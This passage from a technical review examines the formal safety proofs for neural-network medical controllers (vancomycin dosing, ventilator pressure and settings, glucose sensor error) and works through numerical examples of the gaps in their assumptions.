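Connecting the programs takes care, partly because the exponentials are generally irrational. Vehicle therefore receives rounded values above and below each true value, and Rocq checks that the true value lies between them. Which rounded value is safe to use depends on whether the drug enters the blood faster than it leaves. The text of the Vancomycert paper reverses the two cases, but its specification file handles them correctly.

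The second concerns the limit itself. Marabou can't express a strict inequality, and a counterexample to "at most 20" is a value strictly above 20. Sirman and colleagues therefore proved slightly stronger properties. Below 99% of the limit, the sum must be strictly less than the limit. In the last 1%, the network's output must be below a small value $\varepsilon$, and the system counts anything smaller than $\varepsilon$ as no dose. The theorem would apply to a real device only if its software used the same rounding rule.

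### Vancomycin goes into a vein

The formula describes a swallowed dose, but the FDA label for injected vancomycin specifies an infusion into a vein over at least 60 minutes, with 2 grams a day for adults.

This difference can invalidate the guarantee. If the patient in the example receives the permitted 517 mg as a one-hour infusion, the concentration at the end of the hour is about 20.7 mg/L, which is over the limit. If the condition uses the infusion's own peak concentration, the largest permitted dose is about 420 mg.

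The figures in Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* also show what a one-compartment model misses. After repeated one-hour infusions of 1 gram, the average concentration is about 63 mg/L when the infusion ends, 23 mg/L two hours later and 8 mg/L eleven hours after it ends. The fall from 23 to 8 mg/L implies an elimination rate of about 0.12 per hour, at which 63 mg/L would fall only to about 50 mg/L in the first two hours. A model with several compartments would produce the faster early fall, as the drug spreads from the blood into other tissue.

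### One patient's constants

The Rocq proof holds for any positive $k_a$, $k_e$ and $V_d$, as long as $k_a$ and $k_e$ differ. But Marabou requires numerical values for these parameters, so a network that passes for one patient may fail for another.

Daggitt and colleagues illustrate the command with $k_a=3.5$ and $k_e=4.5$, without units. If these are hourly rates, the body would clear half of the drug in about nine minutes. With the volume and limit from the example, a network that passed this check could give 1,239 mg when the drug level is 12 mg/L, which would raise the example patient's concentration to about 29 mg/L.

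| Assumption, at a current level of 12 mg/L | Largest permitted dose |
|---|---|
| Swallowed, $k_a=1.0$, $k_e=0.1$ | 517 mg |
| Swallowed, $k_a=3.5$, $k_e=4.5$ | 1,239 mg |
| Swallowed, $k_a=1.0$, $k_e=0.05$ | 468 mg |
| One-hour infusion, $k_e=0.1$ | 420 mg |
| Instant arrival in the blood, no elimination | 400 mg |

The elimination rate is the constant most likely to change during treatment, because the kidneys remove vancomycin and the drug can injure them. If the rate halves, the ceiling falls from 517 to 468 mg. For a drug given into a vein, the ceiling in the last row of the table, $V_d(C_{\text{safe}}-c)$, is safe at any elimination rate, because a dose $D$ can never raise the concentration by more than $D/V_d$. Using it lowers the ceiling in the example by about a quarter, and the proof then depends only on the volume.

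The volume is also uncertain, and it tends to grow with body weight. The training simulation adjusts it to each patient's age and weight, but the verified condition uses one fixed number, because a volume that depends on weight would introduce a product of two network inputs, which Marabou can't check.

### Drug already in the blood

The theorem allows a patient to start with some drug in the blood, and the network uses that starting concentration to choose the first dose. However, the formula for total concentration adds up only the doses that the network gives. It leaves out the starting drug, and so does the reading that the network receives in the theorem at the second dose.

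In the example, the patient starts at 12 mg/L and receives 517 mg. Twelve hours later, 3.6 mg/L of the original drug remains, along with 3.5 mg/L from the new dose. The theorem's total includes only the 3.5 mg/L, and at that level the condition allows a dose of up to 1,068 mg. That dose would bring the patient's actual peak to about 22.1 mg/L, although the theorem's total would stay near 19.2 mg/L.

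A device that measured the true concentration would read 7.1 mg/L and give no more than 835 mg, so the condition on the network is sound and only the stated theorem is too weak. The error would matter for a device that estimated the level from its own dose log. Adding the starting concentration to the total and letting it decay looks like a simple repair. The induction should still work if any earlier dose had already peaked when the device took over. A patient who arrives an hour after a dose on another ward might not meet that assumption.

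### Temperature, exposure and other drugs

Sirman and colleagues argue that changes in temperature and white cell count can't affect safety because the condition concerns only concentration. This is true as long as both stay in the ranges that Marabou checked, 36.5 to 40 °C and 7.5 to 20 thousand cells per microlitre. The proof doesn't show that they will, and the simulation forced them to stay within preset limits. The check doesn't cover a patient with a fever of 40.5 °C, or one who has recovered to a normal white cell count of 6 thousand. The device could solve this by replacing an out-of-range reading with the nearest value in the range before passing it to the network.

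A ceiling on concentration may not be the right limit for vancomycin. *Navigating Vancomycin and Acute Kidney Injury* reports that the drug's effect depends more on prolonged exposure than on high peaks. *Observed Trough-Based Vancomycin Dosing Decisions Versus Model-Predicted Bayesian AUC-Guided Recommendations* explains that guidelines from 2020 aim for a daily exposure, measured as the area under the concentration curve, of 400 to 600 mg·h/L for a typical infection. If the example patient received the largest permitted dose every 12 hours, the doses would settle at about 800 mg and the daily exposure at about 320 mg·h/L, which is below that target. Raising the limit to 63 mg/L, the level at the end of an ordinary infusion, would allow an exposure of about 1,000 mg·h/L, which is above it. Since exposure is also proportional to dose in this model, a proof could probably limit exposure directly.

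The theorem does not establish whether the doses treat the infection, and a network that never gave a dose would also satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate their network's clinical quality. They used it to show that a trained network can meet the condition.

They claim that the method applies to any oral drug, because a different drug changes only the constants, but this is too broad. Phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, saturates the enzymes that break it down, so the body removes a smaller share of it at higher concentrations. Adding the curves from separate doses would then underestimate the drug's concentration.

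### Control envelopes

Vancomycert builds its safety argument from scratch for one drug. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, reuse arguments that control engineers have already proved. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope, a rule that defines which commands are acceptable in each state without choosing among them. A proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix software with differential equations, shows that any sequence of acceptable commands keeps the system safe indefinitely.

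Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, illustrate this with a deliberately simple car. The car is at position $p$, must keep $p$ above zero, and chooses a new velocity $v$ at least every $T$ seconds. The envelope accepts any velocity with $p+Tv>0$, since the car then can't reach zero before its next decision. The invariant is $p>0$. A network that picks the velocity inherits the guarantee if it satisfies

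$$p>0\ \Rightarrow\ p+Tv>0$$

for every $p$. The condition in Vancomycert has the same structure: if the concentration is within the limit, then the concentration plus the new peak must be too. The car's controller may decide at irregular times, though, while the dosing theorem assumes a fixed interval.

Real envelopes usually contain products of variables, which standard network verifiers can't handle. Teuber and colleagues add an algorithm, Mosaic, that splits a polynomial condition into linear pieces and then checks any apparent counterexample against the original condition. Mosaic should in principle handle a drug volume that depends on weight. Daggitt and colleagues report that Vehicle can't yet use such solvers because they don't support the standard format it needs. They also point out that VerSAILLE connects its network check to its KeYmaera X proof only by a pen-and-paper argument,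 while Vehicle exports one specification to both the network verifier and the theorem prover.

None of Teuber and colleagues' experiments is medical. The largest tested eight networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, each with six layers of 45 ReLU units. They proved two of the eight safe with no time limit for encounters in which the other aircraft flies level. The proofs took 17 and 21 minutes. The other six networks were unsafe. In one case, a network that had told the pilot to climb reversed its advice, and the two aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later. In another experiment, an airship controller performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input range because of unlikely gusts of wind.

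These networks have 270 ReLU units, which Teuber and colleagues consider close to the limit for properties that must hold over a network's whole input range. The dosing network has 192. Sirman and colleagues suggest that much larger networks are possible, since Marabou has handled up to 68 million nodes. But competition results at that scale typically concern small changes around individual inputs, which are much easier to check. The University of Virginia's insulin network has 384 units, more than any network that Teuber and colleagues verified.

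Vancomycin is also an unusually easy drug for this kind of proof. Its condition is a single linear inequality, whereas the aircraft queries combined up to 112 comparisons. An envelope for insulin would probably be closer to the aircraft case, because the acceptable dose depends on glucose and on insulin at several stages of absorption, and in the Bergman model the effect of insulin is a product of two changing quantities. Singh and colleagues prove one insulin control law safe, but a proof for a network would need an envelope, which gives a range of acceptable doses in every state.

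## Ventilation: pressure, volume and oxygen

Proofs should be easier for ventilation than for insulin dosing, because a ventilator can correct its errors far sooner than a drug pump can. But ventilation consists of three control tasks that run at different speeds and have different limits.

The fast control loop makes the airway pressure follow its target curve, and the slow loop chooses the ventilator settings. A third loop runs at a speed in between and adjusts the oxygen in the gas to keep the patient's oxygen saturation (the share of haemoglobin that carries oxygen) inside a target range.

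The usual targets for protecting the lung are a tidal volume of about 6 mL per kilogram of predicted body weight, which is calculated from height and sex, and a plateau pressure below 30 cm H₂O (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*). Plateau pressure is the pressure in the lungs at the end of an inspiration, once gas has stopped flowing. In their own tests, Yu, Liu and colleagues also cap peak airway pressure at 35 cm H₂O. For oxygen, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, agreed a saturation range of 88–96% with physicians.

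| Task | Time between decisions | What the controller sets | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the pressure curve | hundredths of a second | valve openings | peak pressure at most 35 cm H₂O, and never below PEEP |
| Choose the settings | minutes to hours | tidal volume or inspiratory pressure, breathing rate, PEEP | about 6 mL/kg, plateau pressure below 30 cm H₂O, PEEP of 5–12 cm H₂O in the trial protocol described earlier |
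| Adjust oxygen | seconds to minutes | oxygen fraction, 21–100% | saturation of 88–96% |

### One equation for the lung

The usual starting point treats the lungs as one elastic bag behind one tube. In the form that Pfannschmidt, Voigt and colleagues (2025), in *Model-in-the-Loop Simulation of Mechanical Ventilation in Neonates*, use, the pressure at the entrance to the lungs is

$$P=R\,\dot V+\frac{V}{C}+\mathrm{PEEP}.$$

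Here $V$ is the volume of gas above the resting level and $\dot V$ is its flow. The resistance $R$ measures how hard it is to push gas through the airways, and the compliance $C$ measures how much the lungs expand for each unit of pressure. If the ventilator holds the pressure at $\Delta P$ above PEEP, starting from $V=0$, the volume after $t$ seconds is

$$V(t)=C\,\Delta P\left(1-e^{-t/(RC)}\right).$$

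In one example, a ventilator applies a driving pressure $\Delta P$ of 15 cm H₂O for one second, with a resistance $R$ between 5 and 20 cm H₂O·s/L and a compliance $C$ between 0.02 and 0.06 L/cm H₂O. The volume always rises with $C$ and falls with $R$, so its extremes lie at the corners of these ranges.

| Resistance | Compliance | Volume after 1 second | Per kilogram at 70 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.28 L | 3.9 mL |
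| 5 | 0.02 | 0.30 L | 4.3 mL |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.51 L | 7.3 mL |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.87 L | 12.4 mL |

The reachable range is therefore 0.28 to 0.87 L. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range, 0.17 to 0.90 L, because it treats the $C$ in front of the bracket and the $C$ in the exponent as independent.

With a PEEP of 5, the airway pressure is at most 20 cm H₂O in all four cases, far below the limit of 35. But the volume varies threefold and reaches twice the usual target. Proving that the pressure stays below its limit therefore does not prove that the volume is safe.

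Keeping every lung in the range at or below 6 mL/kg would require lowering the driving pressure to about 7.3 cm H₂O. The stiffest lung would then receive only 1.9 mL/kg, and hardly any of that would get past the airways to where the blood takes up oxygen. A pressure controller that respects a volume limit therefore has to measure volume and adjust to the patient.

Fixing the volume instead and letting the pressure vary works better here. A breath of 6 mL/kg is 0.42 L for this patient, so the plateau pressure is $0.42/C+\mathrm{PEEP}$, which is at most 21 cm H₂O plus PEEP. It stays below 30 for every lung in the range as long as PEEP is below 9. With a PEEP of 12, the stiffest lung reaches 33.

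The volume limit also holds for any number of breaths. In the model, $V$ moves towards $C\,\Delta P$ during inspiration and towards zero during expiration, so the range from 0 to $C\,\Delta P$ is an invariant. At a driving pressure of 15, the volume can't exceed 0.9 L in this range of lungs, even if the patient never has time to exhale fully.

### Patients who breathe, leak and cough

All of this assumes a patient who makes no effort to breathe. When a patient inhales, the respiratory muscles pull on the lungs while the ventilator pushes. The usual way to model this is to add a muscle pressure $P_{\text{mus}}$, which varies over time:

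$$R\,\dot V+\frac{V}{C}=P-\mathrm{PEEP}+P_{\text{mus}}(t).$$

Kitware's *Mechanical Ventilator Methodology*, which documents the open-source physiology simulator Pulse, includes an example of how much a patient's effort can increase a breath. The patient has a resistance of 13 and a compliance of 0.05, and the ventilator raises the pressure from 5 to 19 cm H₂O for one second. Without effort, the equation gives a breath of 0.55 L. With the same ventilator settings, a mechanical test lung that also imitated an inhalation effort of 13 cm H₂O took in 1.05 L.

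Patients can also trigger breaths themselves. In another of Kitware's examples, the ventilator is set to 12 breaths a minute but the patient triggers 25. With an inspiration of 1.1 seconds, that leaves 1.3 seconds to exhale instead of 3.9. In the one-compartment model, about 11% of each breath is still in the lung when the next one starts, compared with almost none at 12 breaths a minute. A tool that computes reachable sets has to account for every moment when the patient might trigger a breath, much as the tool in the 2017 insulin study had to account for every pump rate the controller might choose.

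When gas leaks around the tube or mask, less reaches the lungs than the ventilator delivers. Pulse models a leak as an extra path to the open air with its own resistance. If that resistance is 100 cm H₂O·s/L, a pressure of 20 cm H₂O drives out 0.2 L during a one-second inspiration. A controller that measures delivered gas would overestimate the breath and might lower the pressure too far. If it measures exhaled gas, it would underestimate the breath, because some gas leaks out during exhalation, and it might raise the pressure on lungs that are already full.

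A cough makes $P_{\text{mus}}$ strongly negative. Suppose the valves are closed, the airway is at 20 cm H₂O and the chest muscles add 40 cm H₂O. The airway pressure rises to 60 cm H₂O, whatever the controller does. If the stated disturbances include such a cough, no controller can guarantee that pressure never exceeds 35 cm H₂O. A developer can still prove a requirement about the response, for example that the outlet valve opens within a stated time whenever the pressure passes the limit.

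Even a detailed model can get volume wrong. For a patient with stiff lungs under pressure control, the Pulse simulator gave a tidal volume of 409 mL, 22% below the 528 mL from the physical ventilator and test lung. An underestimate is dangerous when proving an upper limit on volume, because the real volume could exceed a limit that the simulated volume meets. Under volume control, the simulated and measured volumes differed by only about 1% for the same patient. Kitware attributes the gaps partly to sensor lag and to the real ventilator's slightly longer inspirations.

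### A neural network on the valves

Conventional ventilators track the pressure curve with PID controllers, which can overshoot the target and then oscillate around it. In *Machine Learning for Mechanical Ventilation Control*, Suo, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) tested whether a neural network could do better. The team, from Google and Princeton University, built ten rigs, each connecting an open-source ventilator to an artificial lung with three settings for compliance and three for resistance.

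Suo and colleagues first trained a simulator. A PID controller drove the valve while software added random pushes, some at the start of the breath and some in the middle, and the rig recorded the resulting pressures. Networks trained on these records learned to predict the next pressure from recent pressures and valve commands. Each lung setting had its own simulator, with extra networks for the first moments of a breath. They report that physics-based models have errors about ten times larger than a learned model can achieve.

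They then trained the controller inside the simulator. The controller's command is the output of a PID controller plus a correction from a network. Because the simulator is also a network, they could calculate directly how each weight in the controller affects the tracking error. Training took about 100 simulated breaths, while two standard reinforcement learning algorithms needed tens of thousands to reach similar scores. The controller's network acts only during inspiration, and a fixed rule handles expiration.

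In *Machine Learning for Mechanical Ventilation Control*, Suo and Hazan (2022) tested the controller on the physical lung against the best PID settings from an exhaustive search. They measured error as the average absolute difference between actual and target pressure over six standard curves. The error was up to 22% lower than with PID when each lung setting had its own controller, and up to 32% lower when one controller had to serve all the lung settings in the comparison. The second result matters more for patients, whose lungs differ and change during treatment.

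An average error gives little information about the highest pressure in the worst breath. Suo and colleagues claim no formal guarantee. In their experiments, separate software stopped the run if pressure or volume passed a threshold, and the ventilator had a mechanical safety valve as a backup.

A proof could use the learned simulator as the patient model, since Wu and colleagues verified controllers for systems they had also represented as networks. But the simulator is least reliable in boundary cases, which matter most for a safety proof. Suo and colleagues describe the real system as chaotic in those cases, but they collected data only near the path of a safe PID controller and evaluated the simulator only in situations relevant to ordinary control.

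Because the network corrects a PID loop, the controller's design may allow an easier proof. If the software limited the correction to a fixed range, a proof could treat it as a bounded disturbance on the loop, without analysing the network. A narrower range would make the proof easier but leave the network less room to improve on PID.

All the tests used artificial lungs that imitated fully sedated patients. Suo and Hazan list spontaneous breathing, coughing and ventilation through a mask as open problems, and they invited others to build better simulators in public competitions. A later study, *Ventilator pressure prediction using recurrent neural network* (2024), uses a network to forecast the pressure but not to operate the valves.

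### Learned ventilator settings

Networks that choose ventilator settings learn from hospital records. *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepVent, which recommends tidal volume, PEEP and oxygen fraction every four hours for the first 72 hours. The network has two layers of 256 ReLU units, takes 36 patient variables as input and chooses among 343 combinations of settings. The main reward in training is survival at 90 days.

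A smaller reward depends on the change in a standard severity score. As printed, the formula gives a positive reward when the score rises, which means the patient is getting sicker. This may be a misprint, and the 2026 system of Yu and colleagues uses the opposite sign.

A network trained on records may overrate treatments that doctors rarely gave, so DeepVent's training method lowers their estimated value. Kondrup and colleagues support their claim of safety in three ways:

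- Most of DeepVent's recommendations fell in ranges that clinical studies support. The commonest tidal volume was 5 to 7.5 mL/kg, while a network trained without the correction often recommended more than 15.
- DeepVent's estimated values stayed plausible for unusual patients, the quarter of the group with at least one extreme measurement.
- An estimate from past records put the expected outcome at 0.74 on a scale where 1 means that everyone survives, compared with 0.50 for the physicians.

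The first argument applies to most recommendations but not all, and only to each setting separately. Yousuf and colleagues show that checking settings separately can mislead, because a tidal volume that is common in the hospital can still be wrong for the patient who receives it. Their trained policies and the clinicians had similar overall distributions of tidal volume. But when they measured how usual each choice was for that patient, given the other settings, one of the policies was very far from clinical practice.

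Yousuf and colleagues restrict one version of their system to combinations of settings that occur in the data, which leaves 1,870 of 26,880. This guarantee about the output holds by construction, but it is narrow. They acknowledge that the system may still recommend something unsafe if clinicians once did it, and a combination that suited one patient may harm another. The policy they expect clinicians to accept most readily outputs continuous values and doesn't use this list.

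Yu and colleagues went further and tested their policy in a loop with 98 "digital twins", simulated patients whose parameters come from a range calibrated on data from a hospital in Aachen. The policy is a Transformer that chooses among 13,440 combinations of five settings every two hours. A run met the safety constraints if blood oxygen pressure was at least 60 mmHg, blood carbon dioxide pressure at most 60 mmHg, and peak airway pressure at most 35 cm H₂O.

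| Policy | Score estimated from records | Met all constraints in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' Transformer | 0.87 | 48% |
| DeepVent's method | 0.79 | 35% |
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 44% |

DeepVent's method was estimated from records to be far better than the clinicians, but it did worse than them in simulation. This undermines the third argument for DeepVent's safety, because that argument relies on the same kind of estimate. Yu and colleagues also conclude that such estimates can be unreliable.

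They call their method "safety-guaranteed", but it broke at least one constraint more than half the time, even in simulation. Its lead over the clinicians is also small. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 98, so they are probably shares of 98 patients. If so, the method met all the constraints for 47 patients and the clinicians did for 43.

The constraints also do not limit tidal volume, although the policy sets pressure. The policy mostly chose an inspiratory pressure of 15 to 25 cm H₂O. If 25 is the pressure above PEEP, the most compliant lung in the worked example would take in about 21 mL/kg. The carbon dioxide limit would not rule this out, because large breaths lower carbon dioxide.

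A developer can enforce some limits without verification by deleting the forbidden settings from the list. Limits that depend on the patient's condition are harder to enforce, as are limits on how much a setting can change between decisions. Neither DeepVent nor the Transformer receives the current ventilator settings as an input, so nothing in either network prevents PEEP from jumping from 5 to 15 from one decision to the next. The surrounding software would have to limit the size of each step.

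For now, these systems are meant to advise clinicians. Kondrup and colleagues argue that advice carries practically no risk if a physician can reject it. Yousuf and colleagues warn that a recommendation may still bias the physician. They planned a prospective study in hospitals in Germany, Spain and Poland, because all their results so far came from past records.

### Oxygen and carbon dioxide

The lung equation doesn't include oxygen, so a proof about saturation requires a model of gas exchange. Pfannschmidt and colleagues use one with compartments for the lungs, body, brain and the fluid around the brain, and they compared their full model with recordings from two ventilated preterm lambs. Pressure, flow and volume matched closely, though the model used each animal's measured compliance. The carbon dioxide curves had the right shape and timing but clearly the wrong height, because the model's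 balance between producing and removing carbon dioxide differed from each animal's. A proof about blood gases would therefore rest on a weaker model than a proof about pressure or volume.

Closed-loop control for newborns nevertheless began with oxygen. Pfannschmidt and colleagues report that commercial systems for newborns control only oxygenation, while control of carbon dioxide is still being researched.

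The specification needs an upper limit as well as a lower one, because too much oxygen is also harmful. Yu and colleagues' test has no upper limit, so a patient with a blood oxygen pressure of 100 mmHg passes it, even though that is outside the range of 55 to 80 mmHg that Yousuf and colleagues use.

The oxygen loop also can't be verified entirely by itself, because once the gas is pure oxygen, only a change in PEEP or another setting can help if saturation is still too low. The proof also has to account for errors in the saturation sensor.

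### Proofs about conventional ventilator software

Researchers have also applied formal methods to the ordinary software that runs ventilators. *The Mechanical Lung Ventilator Case Study* (Bonfanti and Gargantini, 2024) provides a specification for researchers to model and verify at ABZ 2024, a conference on formal methods. The specification is based on the Mechanical Ventilator Milano, which was developed during the COVID-19 pandemic.

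Several teams have modelled mechanical ventilators with different formal tools. Mammar (2024), in *An Event-B Model of a Mechanical Lung Ventilator*, modelled the two breathing modes in Event-B, a method in which a developer describes software as events that change its state and proves that no event can break the stated invariants. Van Dortmont, Keiren and Willemse (2024), in *Modelling and Analysing a Mechanical Lung Ventilator in mCRL2*, translated the requirements into formulas about sequences of events, which a program can check against every possible run of the model. A talk at the SPLASH (2023) conference described similar work on another ventilator prototype with UPPAAL, a tool for systems with timing constraints. The analysis led to improvements in the prototype's requirements and specification.

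These proofs cover the device's logic, meaning which mode it is in, what may happen next and when. A typical requirement would be that the ventilator starts a breath if the patient hasn't triggered one within a set time. Software errors in this logic can be fatal, so the proofs are valuable, but they don't bound the volume of air in the patient's lungs, which depends on resistance, compliance and effort.

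These proofs also depend on the requirements being right. Mammar's abstract describes pressure-controlled ventilation as the mode in which the patient starts breaths and pressure support as the one with a fixed cycle, which reverses the usual meanings. This is probably a slip in the abstract, but a proof could still succeed if a model's requirements contained the same error.

### No closed-loop proof for a neural ventilator

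A search of one large preprint server found no closed-loop proof of a neural ventilator controller. It returned seven papers on neural control in general, none about ventilation. A proof may have been published elsewhere.

One of the seven, *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), studies an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera. It divides the possible states into small cells and works out which cells the system can reach from each one, allowing conclusions about unlimited time. It also finds that a controller can be verified over more of the state space if it decides less often. This is a problem for the pressure loop, which needs frequent decisions to follow a curve that rises within a fraction of a second.

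The pressure loop still looks like a better candidate for verification than insulin. The simplest lung model has one state variable, compared with ten in the insulin study. Pfannschmidt and colleagues' model takes 50 readings a second, so a one-second inspiration takes 50 rounds of calculation, as many as CORA completed for a drone with 12 state variables. Each breath also ends close to where it began, so a set of starting states could serve as an invariant from one breath to the next.

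Such a proof would need ranges for resistance and compliance, a bound on the patient's effort, and a model of the delays in the valves and tubing. The delays may be the hardest part, since Suo and colleagues attribute some of the errors in physics-based models to these delays. The effort bound would determine how useful the result is. If a patient can add 8 cm H₂O throughout the breath, the largest volume in the worked example rises from 0.87 to 1.33 L. A proof that assumed no effort would cover only deeply sedated or paralysed patients.

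## What the guarantee assumes about the sensor

A guarantee concerns the patient's true state, but the controller computes its command from a sensor reading, which can be wrong. The clause $\forall e\in\mathcal E$ in the general formula therefore requires the guarantee to hold for every sensor error in the set $\mathcal E$. Whoever writes the proof chooses that set.

The simple drug loop from the section on reachable sets shows what an error does. There, the next concentration was $0.5c+0.5u$, the network gave $u=\mathrm{ReLU}(30-2c)$, and the range from 8 to 12 mg/L was an invariant. If the network receives $c+e$ instead of $c$, and the dose stays above zero, then

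$$c_{\text{next}}=15-0.5c-e.$$

The proof still holds with reading errors of up to 1 mg/L in either direction, because a concentration between 8 and 12 still leads to one between 8 and 12. It fails with errors of up to 1.5 mg/L, because a patient at 8 whose reading is 6.5 receives a dose that takes the concentration to 12.5. The range from 7 to 13 is then an invariant, which would still be safe if the toxic limit were 15. Each extra 1 mg/L of reading error widens the range by 2 mg/L on each side, because the effects of earlier errors have not fully faded by the next reading.

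### A vancomycin dose based on a wrong reading

The dose condition that Sirman and colleagues verified in Vancomycert has no term for reading error. In the earlier example, with a limit of 20 mg/L and a reading of 12 mg/L, it permits a dose of 517 mg. At 0.0155 mg/L per milligram, that dose can add 8 mg/L.

If the true level is 15 mg/L, the level plus the peak of the 517 mg dose comes to 23 mg/L. To keep the sum within 20 mg/L, the dose would have to be at most $5/0.0155$, or about 323 mg.

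The patient's concentration would actually peak at about 20.3 mg/L, because the original 15 mg/L declines while the body absorbs the dose. The condition ignores that decline, which happens to offset most of the error. The offset is smaller when the drug is given intravenously. A one-hour infusion of 420 mg, the maximum for that route at a reading of 12, would raise the same patient's concentration to about 21.6 mg/L.

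The repair is simple if the error has a known limit $\delta$. The true level is then at most $r+\delta$, where $r$ is the reading, so the network has to satisfy

$$r+\delta+0.0155\,D\le20.$$

This is still linear, so Marabou could check it, and the induction over doses works as before. The check would also have to cover readings above the limit of 20 mg/L, where the published specification stops, because a patient at 19 mg/L may produce a reading of 22.

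| Largest reading error (mg/L) | Largest dose at a reading of 12 mg/L | Highest reading that allows any dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 517 mg | 20 mg/L |
| 1 | 452 mg | 19 mg/L |
| 3 | 323 mg | 17 mg/L |
| 5 | 194 mg | 15 mg/L |
| 8 | none | 12 mg/L |

A late reading does less harm here than a wrong one. Once the previous dose has peaked, the drug level only falls, so an hour-old reading overstates the present level and the condition permits a smaller dose than it would with a current one. Glucose can rise or fall, so a late reading can be too high or too low.

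### Bounds, distributions and lists of faults

The simplest sensor model is a hard bound, where every reading lies within a stated distance of the true value. Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan used a bound of 10 mg/dL in their proof about the multi-basal insulin controller, and the falsification search on the overnight controller used 20 mg/dL. A hard bound suits reachable sets because a tool can widen them by that amount at each reading. But the bound doesn't restrict how one error relates to the next, so the proof must cover even a sensor whose error swings from +10 to −10 mg/dL every five minutes.

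A proof that uses a probability distribution of sensor error sizes can conclude only that glucose stays in range with some probability. That probability depends on the largest errors, for which there is the least data. For example, *Clinical Impact of Blood Glucose Monitoring Accuracy* simulates fingerstick meters with a curve that, at low glucose, is fitted to the share of readings within 5, 10 and 15 mg/dL of a reference. The formula for the curve determines how often errors larger than 15 mg/dL occur.

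The third option is a list of faults, such as a missing reading or a reading that is falsely low for half an hour, each with limits on its size and duration. The verifier then follows a separate branch for every moment at which a fault may begin, much as it would for a patient who can trigger a breath at any time. *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* describes a controller whose core algorithm assumes working hardware, and names two major faults that break this assumption: pressure on the glucose sensor, and insulin that fails to get through the tubing into the body. A proof based on such a list does not cover any fault left off the list.

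### How glucose sensors go wrong

Vettoretti, Battocchio and colleagues (2019), in *Development of an Error Model for a Factory-Calibrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensor*, fitted an error model to 79 Dexcom G6 sensors, each worn for ten days. Clinic staff had measured the wearers' blood glucose every 15 minutes during three 12-hour sessions. The model splits the error into three parts:

$$\text{reading}(t)=a(t)\,G_s(t)+b+v(t).$$

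$G_s$ is the glucose in the fluid under the skin, which follows blood glucose with a lag. The gain $a(t)$ and the offset $b$ describe imperfect calibration, and $v$ is random noise.

| Part of the model | Median sensor | Middle half of sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Lag time constant | 3.8 minutes | 2.4 to 6.0 minutes |
| Gain at the start | 0.95 | 0.86 to 1.03 |
| Offset | 6.4 mg/dL | 2.4 to 10.5 mg/dL |
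| New noise at each reading (standard deviation) | 3.2 mg/dL | 2.5 to 3.9 mg/dL |

When glucose falls steadily, a lag of this kind makes the reading too high by the time constant multiplied by the rate of fall. At 2 mg/dL per minute, the median sensor would read about 8 mg/dL too high. Vettoretti and colleagues cite a tracer experiment that found a physiological lag of about 11 minutes, and suggest that the sensor's software may compensate for part of it. If a sensor had the full 11-minute lag, it would read 92 mg/dL when a patient's glucose was falling through 70 mg/dL at this rate.

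The median sensor's calibration is close to right, so it reads about 73 when the true value is 70. But a sensor with both gain and offset at the upper quartile reads 83 for the same true value. The gain also drifts along a curve over the ten days, so a sensor that reads correctly on the first day may not on the fifth.

**Noise.** The noise at one reading depends on the two before it:

$$v_k=1.30\,v_{k-1}-0.42\,v_{k-2}+w_k,$$

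where $w_k$ is the new noise. With these median values, the standard deviation of $v$ works out at about 8.7 mg/dL, nearly three times that of $w$. Noise at successive readings has a correlation of about 0.92. Averaging six readings would cut independent noise by a factor of 2.4, but it cuts this noise by only about 12%.

If the noise is roughly normal, it alone exceeds 10 mg/dL at about a quarter of readings and 20 mg/dL at about six readings a day. The 10 mg/dL bound in the 2017 proof would therefore be false for this sensor many times each night, before counting the calibration error. (That proof had the lag in its patient model.)

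Turning the noise model into a hard bound doesn't work well either. If a verifier assumes that each $w_k$ stays within three standard deviations, or 9.6 mg/dL, the worst case is 9.6 at every reading in the same direction. Under the formula, these add up to 60 mg/dL in half an hour and eventually to 80, which is more than nine standard deviations of $v$. Such a run is so improbable that no patient would ever experience it, but a proof has to cover it, and hardly any insulin controller could tolerate an 80 mg/dL error.

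Other studies show that parts of the sensor error model vary between devices and settings. *Measurement delay associated with the Guardian® RT continuous glucose monitoring system* found that, after correction for lag and calibration, the remaining error was consistently positive or consistently negative for some wearers. *Factory-Calibrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* compared three brands on the same people and found that pairs of sensors differed by 10% to 16% on average at home. A proof that uses one brand's error model does not apply to a pump that accepts another brand.

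Manufacturers usually report a single average, the mean absolute relative difference from a reference measurement. *Toward standardized continuous glucose monitoring validation* lists about 8% for the Dexcom G7 and the FreeStyle Libre 3, from studies under mostly controlled conditions with laboratory references. It lists 17.2% for a Sinocare sensor in 36 people at home, where the reference was a fingerstick meter, which has its own errors. In diabetes emergencies, *Accuracy and Reliability of Intermittent Scanning and Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring Systems* found 10.8% for two Libre models. The relative error was largest below 70 mg/dL, where a controller most needs a correct reading, at 13.9%, though this figure comes from only 65 pairs of readings. The error was also higher on the first day of wear (13.6%) than later (10.4%).

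A sensor's average error doesn't give a bound on the error of individual readings, though the distribution of errors comes closer. *Accuracy of a Fourth-Generation Subcutaneous Continuous Glucose Sensor* tested an older Medtronic sensor with an insulin pump. Of 12,090 readings, 88.2% were within 20% of the laboratory value, 96.1% within 30% and 98.9% within 40%. At one reading every five minutes, the remaining 1.1% would be about three readings a day.

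### Compression lows, missing readings and a recall

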